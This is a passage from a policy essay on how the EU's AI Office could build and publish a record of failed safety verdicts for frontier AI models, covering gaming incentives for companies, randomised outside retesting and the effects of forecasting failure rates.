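The EU's AI Office receives the safety reports, so it is well placed to build the missing record of failures. Each report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for release would no longer hold. The Office could check a year later whether any of those conditions had occurred, which would be fairer than deciding afterwards what counts as a failure.

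The Office might receive enough verdicts for a failure rate to be useful. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies each released two models a year and assessed the four risks the Code always requires (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the Office would receive 80 verdicts a year. Many would share tests and safeguards, so they would count as fewer than 80 independent cases.

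### How publishing a rate could change it

Once a failure rate affects a company's reputation or its freedom to release models, the company has a reason to lower the rate. It could do so by improving its tests, but also by wording its verdicts so vaguely that nothing could contradict them, discouraging outsiders from retesting its models, or withholding more borderline models.

Publishing the figure could also raise the rate of reversals, if it alarms people and they search harder for errors. A company that welcomed the extra scrutiny would then look worse than one that resisted it.

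A regulator could reduce both problems by having outsiders retest a random sample of verdicts, with the same effort for every company. Companies would not know in advance which verdicts would be retested. Some arrangements for this already exist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the findings. The EU Code forbids developers to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow its conditions, and normally lets developers delay publication by no more than 30 business days. It also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report one.

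Forecasting the failure rate can also change it. If a regulator predicts that 15% of verdicts will fail and developers respond by improving their tests, perhaps only 5% will. Her forecast would then be inaccurate but useful. She could make it easier to judge by giving two figures in advance, one assuming developers change nothing and one assuming they adopt a particular improvement.

Publishing a single failure rate for the whole industry gives each company less reason to hide its failures, but also less reason to prevent them. If a company issues a tenth of all verdicts and has an average failure rate, halving its own failures lowers the industry's rate by only a twentieth. Publishing each company's rate would reward improvement more, but the figures would be very uncertain and companies would be more tempted to manipulate them. A compromise would be to publish the industry's rate and privately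 use each company's own record to decide how much outside testing its next model needs.
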